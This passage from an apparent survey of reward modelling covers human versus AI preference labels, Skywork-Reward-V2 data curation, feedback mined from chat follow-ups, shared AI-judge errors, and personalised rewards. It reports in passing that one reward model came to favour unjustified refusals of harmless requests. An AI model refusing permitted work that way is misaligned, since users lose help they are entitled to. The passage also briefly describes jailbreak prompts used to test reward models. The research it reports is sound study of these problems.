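If both predictions are 0.9, $s$ is 0.09. If the small model predicts 0.9 but the stronger models average 0.3, $s$ is 0.57, so that pair is a much higher priority for human labeling. Near-ties also score fairly high, because $s$ is 0.25 when both predictions are 0.5. A human label may add little for these pairs, since the AI label already shows that the two choices are about equally likely.

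Ding and colleagues adjust these scores to prioritize a designated group and people whose preferences the AI labels capture poorly. With human labels for 20% of comparisons, the policy closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predictive quality between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. The true labels were synthetic preferences for invented people, so mistakes by real judges could reduce the benefit.

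### Correcting AI labels with a random sample

Human labels can also correct a model's average error on pairs that nobody checks. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Ding and colleagues adapt, does this in its simplest form by calculating

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average AI label} + \text{average of (human label − AI label)}$$

The first average covers all the pairs, and the second covers a random sample that people have also judged. In the example about shorter answers, the AI chooses the shorter answer in 50% of all pairs. If people choose it 10 percentage points more often than the AI does in the sample, the corrected estimate is 60%.

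The correction saves human labels only when the model is fairly accurate. With unlimited AI labels and 90% agreement between the model and people, reaching a given precision takes about 38% as many human labels as it would without the model. At 75% agreement, the correction saves no human labels, though giving the AI labels half as much weight would still save about a quarter of the human labels.

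Routing complicates this correction because people no longer judge a random sample of pairs. Their disagreement with the model on difficult pairs would overstate its error on easy ones unless developers accounted for how they chose the pairs. Ding and colleagues found that their version of the correction made little difference to average predictive quality but helped the people whose preferences the policy predicted worst.

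### How Skywork reduced 40 million pairs to 26 million

*Skywork-Reward-V2* combined several of these ideas on a much larger scale. It collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written prompts or responses for over 99% of the pairs, and many of the existing labels were unreliable.

The project began with a loop that ran eight times and covered about a million pairs:

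1. Human annotators check some pairs under a strict protocol. Their verdicts are the gold labels.
2. A reward model trains on AI-labelled pairs, and the researchers test it against the gold labels.
3. The system retrieves new pairs that resemble the ones the reward model found difficult.
4. A group of language models labels the new pairs, with similar gold-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

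In the third step, the system retrieves eight similar pairs for each gold pair that the reward model ranks wrongly. If the model ranks a gold pair correctly with probability $p$, the system retrieves $8(1-p)$ similar pairs, rounded up, which is four pairs at 60% and one at 90%. In the fourth step, each language model answers several times, and the system combines the answers first within each model and then across models.

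The researchers then filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work, using the best reward model from the loop and a second "gold" reward model trained only on human-verified labels. A pair could stay if its original label agreed with the gold reward model and with either the best reward model or the AI judges. They used the AI judges mostly on pairs whose labels differed from the best reward model's preference. They kept 26 million pairs and rejected 14 million.

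Humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, less than 2% of the final 26 million. The true number may be much lower, because the reported rate of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for roughly nine months comes to about 80,000 to 120,000. Fewer than 20 annotators took part, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair.

### What the human labels added

The quality of the preference pairs mattered far more than their number. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data produced almost no improvement, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to outperform the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

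The researchers repeated the loop with no human-labelled examples to separate the effect of human guidance from that of AI filtering. The table gives average scores on reward model benchmarks.

| Training data | Start | After four rounds | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| AI filtering without human guidance | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
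| Filtering with human guidance, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

A test of the first round gave a similar result. AI labelling alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Including similar human-labelled examples in the prompt raised it by another 0.9 points. Direct human curation raised the starting score by 2.3 points.

However, the human annotators had a lot of help. In another experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also saw AI-written notes on what a good response needed, and to 3.2 points under the full protocol, which let them use search engines and language models to check claims and code. Most of the benefit came from careful checking, and labels based on first impressions were only slightly more useful than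 AI labels.

The project's annotators also prioritised objective pairs that were easy to verify, and discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which response was better. The resulting labels are clearer than ordinary preference labels but contain less information about matters of taste.

### Feedback from ordinary use

People who use a chat model often reveal what they think of a response in their next message, for example by pointing out an error, repeating the request or saying thank you. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, turned such messages into training data without asking anyone to compare responses.

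Peng and colleagues used WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and language models. A language model sorted users' follow-up messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, with an ambiguous level in the middle. They discarded most of the ambiguous cases, which left 186,000 responses with a label from 1 to 4. Their reward model predicts the probability that a response's label exceeds 1, 2 and 3. Its score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6.

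The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on a benchmark that pairs good answers with worse ones written in a more attractive style. The best conventional reward model that Peng and colleagues tested scored 62.8%, although the 8-billion-parameter *Skywork-Reward-V2* scores 86.5%. Online DPO with the new reward model raised a Llama 3.1 policy's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1% to 62.6%, while a conventional reward model raised it to 60.4%. With the dataset size held fixed, feedback from ten times as many users consistently produced better reward models.

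These labels come from an unrepresentative set of reactions. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% expressed no clear opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Users also can't complain about problems they don't notice. If broken code and dangerous medical doses were equally common, but users reported 30% of the code errors and 2% of the dose errors, complaints about code would outnumber complaints about doses by fifteen to one. A user who believes the wrong dose might ask an interested follow-up question, which the classifier could count as positive.

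Peng and colleagues tried to recover some missing positive feedback by counting an ambiguous response as good if the user praised a nearby response on the same topic. This added about 12,000 examples. In a manual check of 20 cases, 90% supported the assumption, but with a sample that small, the true figure could plausibly be from about 70% to 99%.

Refusals caused a more serious problem, because users often complained when a model correctly declined a harmful request. A language model found 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the dataset, and Peng and colleagues corrected their labels. The correction raised a 4-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on requests that deserved a refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. However, it also made the reward model more likely to favour unjustified refusals, lowering its accuracy on harmless requests from 97.0% to 72.0%.

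### Errors that AI judges share

Like an ensemble of reward models, a group of AI judges can't correct mistakes its members share. *Skywork-Reward-V2* tested its filters by having people judge random samples of the pairs each filter kept and of the labels it reversed.

| Reward models used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
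| Earlier Skywork model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
| Both earlier models | 71% | 60% |
| Best reward model from the loop | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold reward models | 86% | 92% |

Combining the two earlier models worked no better than using the larger one alone. The combination should have done better than either model if their errors were independent, so this result suggests that they made many of the same mistakes. Both came from the same series and may have learned those mistakes from similar data. The gold reward model did much better because it learned from human-verified labels.

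AI judges had a similar problem before they saw human examples. The table shows how often each labelling method matched the project's gold labels.

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| AI judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| AI judges with human curation and similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |

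The rise from 75% to 93% more than triples the information each label carries about the human verdict, from 0.19 to 0.63 bits by the earlier capacity formula. The researchers also noticed strong biases in individual language models, particularly on questions with several right answers or none. But the comparison favours AI-assisted methods, because the people who produced the gold labels also used AI tools. If those tools misled them, the gold labels would contain some of the same errors.

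In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) trained models without preference labels, giving higher rewards to responses that were more predictable to a second model. When a small Qwen model served as its own second model, the trained policy beat the original in 63% of comparisons. With a larger Gemma model as the second model, it won 70%. This may be because a different family has different blind spots, but the Gemma model was also more capable, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of shared errors. Using a larger Qwen model as the second model gave no additional gain, which makes size a less likely explanation.

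Shared errors are less of a concern where a tool can check the answer. The Skywork researchers found language models more efficient and reliable than their annotators on mathematics and code. A panel of their AI judges scored 87.8% on a benchmark of objectively correct answers, compared with 83.4% for their best reward model. On a benchmark of human preferences, the reward model did better, scoring 79.8% to the panel's 75.7%. The case for human labels is therefore strongest on subjective questions, where there is no independent way to check an AI judge's verdict.

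Like active selection, routing by disagreement can miss an error the models share, such as the dangerous dose, because they give the wrong answer with apparent confidence. Xu and colleagues ask people to check a sample of the most trusted labels, but the sample covers less than 0.1% of the data, or fewer than 100 pairs in a dataset of 100,000. If one trusted label in 200 contained the dangerous error, even a random sample of 100 would miss it about 61% of the time.

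A larger random sample would be more likely to include the error, but auditors would still have to notice it. The gains from Skywork's verification protocol suggest that auditors would do better with time and tools to check claims. An auditor who only chooses the more convincing answer may confirm the AI judge's mistake.

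## When each person gives only a few labels

Careful auditors can establish whether a dose is dangerous, but not how long an answer should be, because people want different things. Learning what one person wants takes labels from that person, and even large datasets have few labels per person. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) kept only the 1,287 people with at least six conversations, who averaged six each. In *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) consider this enough to test a model but too little to fine-tune one. At the 0.28 bits per label implied by the earlier repeat study, six labels are barely enough to tell apart three equally common kinds of person.

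Pooling everyone's labels hides how few each person gave. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers by a reward gap of 2, and 40% prefer long answers by the same amount. Each person picks their preferred length 88% of the time, so short answers win about 58% of the pooled comparisons. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these labels gives short answers a lead of only 0.3, a mild preference that nobody in this population holds.

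Training then amplifies this mild preference. If the policy starts by writing short and long answers equally often, training with a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$ makes 96% of its answers short. The 40% of people who wanted long answers almost never get them, however many labels developers collect.

### What a pooled fit recovers

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the judge was. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory:

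$$B(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} p(a\succ b)$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of responses, and $p(a\succ b)$ is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers $a$ to $b$. The result assumes unlimited data and equally frequent pairs. It follows from the fact that, at the best fit, each response's predicted wins match its actual wins:

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_b) = \sum_{b\neq a}p(a\succ b)$$

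A response that wins more often therefore needs a higher reward.

The Borda count records how often people prefer a response, but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant is worth 10 points to the 20% of users with low incomes and minus 1 point to the other 80%, who find it annoying. The mention is worth 1.2 points on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

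The ranking matches average utility when hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every response. Otherwise, it can be wrong even if, in every pair, a majority prefers the response with the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. People's response times might supply the missing information about how strongly they prefer one response to another.

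Hidden context can also come from the instructions. Anthropic asked judges which response was more helpful in half of its comparisons and which was less harmful in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels. The researchers then trained a model to predict a range of possible rewards for each response and ranked responses by the low end of that range. This reduced the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method can detect that judges disagree about a response, but it can't identify which answer a particular user would want.

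### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion. This is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that a method learns, in the worst case. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(b(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $b$ sets how reliably choices follow utility. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

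$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

however many people take part. At $b=4$, where people choose a perfect response over a worthless one 98% of the time, this is about 2.1.

The proof builds a population whose votes are evenly split on every pair of responses. For example, at $b=4$, suppose 17% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 83% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. A's average utility is 0.17, about twice the 0.083 of any other response, but votes on every pair split 50–50, so nothing in the data distinguishes A from the rest.

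RLHF can do considerably worse than this limit. When a KL constraint restricts the policy, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $b$. This happens when most comparisons involve a response that the policy can hardly ever produce. The reward model fits those comparisons well at the expense of the ones that affect the policy's choice. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the reference policy.

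Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, looks for a policy that wins, on average, at least half its comparisons against every other allowed policy. This method achieves the best possible guarantee, but its policy still gives everyone the same mixture of responses.

Knowing which groups people belong to can help. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) use one comparison per person to learn a single policy that varies with a user's group memberships, even when groups overlap. They tested the method on comparisons simulated from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. In the group that fared worst, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

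Serving coffees at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning was worse for that group than no learning. Nash learning raised average welfare across the population but lowered it in several groups. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, and a developer might not know which groups matter. A developer also needs about ten times as many comparisons overall to guarantee the same accuracy for a group that makes up 5% of users as for one that makes up 50%.

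### Shared components with personal weights

Many methods don't need predefined groups. They assume that people value the same few qualities in different proportions, so person $i$ has the reward

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,R_k(x,y)$$

Everyone shares the components $R_1,\dots,R_K$, and only the weights $w_{ik}$ differ from person to person. Developers learn the components from many people's labels. For a new person, they keep the components fixed and fit the weights with the usual Bradley–Terry loss on that person's comparisons.

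Bose and colleagues start from a representation with 4,096 numbers, so a separate linear reward model would require estimating 4,096 weights for each person, while a mixture of ten components requires only ten. Under Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's error bound, the number of labels needed is proportional to the number of weights, so the mixture needs roughly 1/400 as many labels from each new person. The example about length has only two kinds of people, and the majority of five answers identifies a person's kind about 99% of the time.

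*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) uses a related design. Each person has an ideal point, a weighted average of shared prototypes, and the reward is higher for responses closer to that point. The researchers added colour filters to images to create two groups with opposing preferences. *PAL* predicted these preferences with 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a pooled model. On real judgements of Reddit summaries, moving from one prototype to five raised accuracy only from 59.3% to 59.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that strict labelling instructions remove differences between people, because annotators apply the developer's criteria instead of their own.

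### Accuracy on new people

The table gives results from Bose and colleagues for people whose labels they did not use to learn the components.

| Data | People | Labels from each new person | Pooled accuracy | Personalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Real | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 labels per training annotator | Real | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 labels per training annotator | Real | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
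| PersonalLLM | Simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |

The PersonalLLM result is the least informative about real people. Its simulated users score responses with weighted mixtures of ten reward models, so the method's main assumption is true by construction. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) uses PersonalLLM and two other common benchmarks whose user preferences are also constructed.

The Reddit results suggest that some of the gain has little to do with personal taste. With 50% more labels from each training annotator, the advantage over the pooled model shrank from 6.2 to 2.4 points, mostly because the pooled model improved, so it may have had too few labels before. The ten-point gain on PRISM is also surprisingly large for four labels per person.

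Other work finds that a few labels can help, though the benefit may level off quickly. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports accuracies of 59.8%, 64.6%, 72.7% and 72.5% with one, two, three and four labelled pairs per user on a test derived from Chatbot Arena. However, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that reward models' ranks on that test barely correlated with their ranks when used to select responses (0.09) or train a policy (0.03). The correlations were also low for a PRISM-based test, at 0.09 and 0.14.

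### A few questions at the time of use

Developers can also ask each new user to compare a few pairs of responses. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) model each person's preferences as a weighted combination of shared components, and choose 10 to 20 comparisons that reduce uncertainty about the weights. With simulated users, five answers were enough to beat a standard reward model. Real users preferred the personalized responses to GPT-4o's default responses in 67% of comparisons.

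*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, a method that shares no information between people. UserAlign generates a pool of responses to one request and asks the user to compare pairs of them. It treats each comparison as error-free and rules out any set of preference weights that contradicts it, which narrows the possibilities quickly.

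They tested this with 960 people recruited online. The table shows how often participants who followed their own tastes preferred the selected response to the model's default.

| Selection method | Food advice, 5 questions | Food advice, 10 questions | Images, 10 questions | Images, 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random response, no questions | 43.8% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| Questions about random pairs | 73.3% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
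| UserAlign | 79.2% | 85.8% | 79.8% | 82.4% |

Most of the gain came from asking any questions at all, and for images the method did only slightly better than random pairs. Treating answers as error-free is risky because one mistaken choice can rule out the best response. Pădurean and colleagues argue that people's preferences are stable within a short session, which is more plausible than saying they are stable over days. But the method starts again with every request, and few users would answer ten questions each time they wanted advice about dinner.

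Information from earlier users can make a new user's first questions less wasteful. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) learn common preference patterns from completed sessions and use them as the starting estimate for each new user. Over 24-question sessions, this removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable loss from showing responses in randomly chosen styles. All the users were simulated students.

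### What pooling costs unusual people

Starting from a common pattern saves labels but pulls each person's estimate towards that pattern. A simple version combines a person's own estimated reward gap, based on $n$ labels, with the population's average gap:

$$\hat g = \frac{n\,g_{\text{own}} + m\,g_{\text{pop}}}{n+m}$$

The constant $m$ sets the strength of pooling. Suppose $m=10$ and people prefer short answers by 0.4 on average. Someone who prefers long answers by 2 has a true gap of −2, but after five labels that person's pooled estimate averages −0.4, a much weaker preference. The table gives the typical error in $\hat g$, estimated roughly from the earlier standard-error formula.

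| Person's true gap | 5 labels, alone | 5 labels, pooled | 50 labels, alone | 50 labels, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (typical) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| −2 (unusual) | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

With five labels, pooling cuts the error for the typical person by two-thirds but increases it for the unusual person. By 50 labels, it makes little difference to either. Personalized methods usually have only a few labels per person, as in the left of this table, where the choice of whether to pool matters most. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows the benefit with simulated personas. Weights estimated using prior assumptions varied less between small sets of labels than weights fitted to the labels alone.

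A better description of the population can reduce the harm. In the original example, a starting estimate that allows for two groups would let the model quickly place someone who likes long answers in the right one. But a person can still fall outside every group. If no component measures whether an answer uses humour, for instance, no number of labels can teach the model that someone dislikes jokes. Adding components lets the model represent more tastes, but Chen and colleagues found that new people then had to supply more labels. With too few labels per person, their method did worse than a single pooled model.

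*PerSPL* (2026) tries to make up for short user histories by predicting each user's preferences on unlabelled responses and training on those predictions. As with other AI labels, an early mistake about an unusual person can become training data.

Average accuracy can hide these losses. If pooling raised accuracy from 65% to 72% for 95% of people and lowered it from 65% to 50% for the rest, the average would still rise to 70.9%. Developers would need to measure accuracy separately for the people whose choices differ most from the common pattern, which requires enough labels from those people to identify them.
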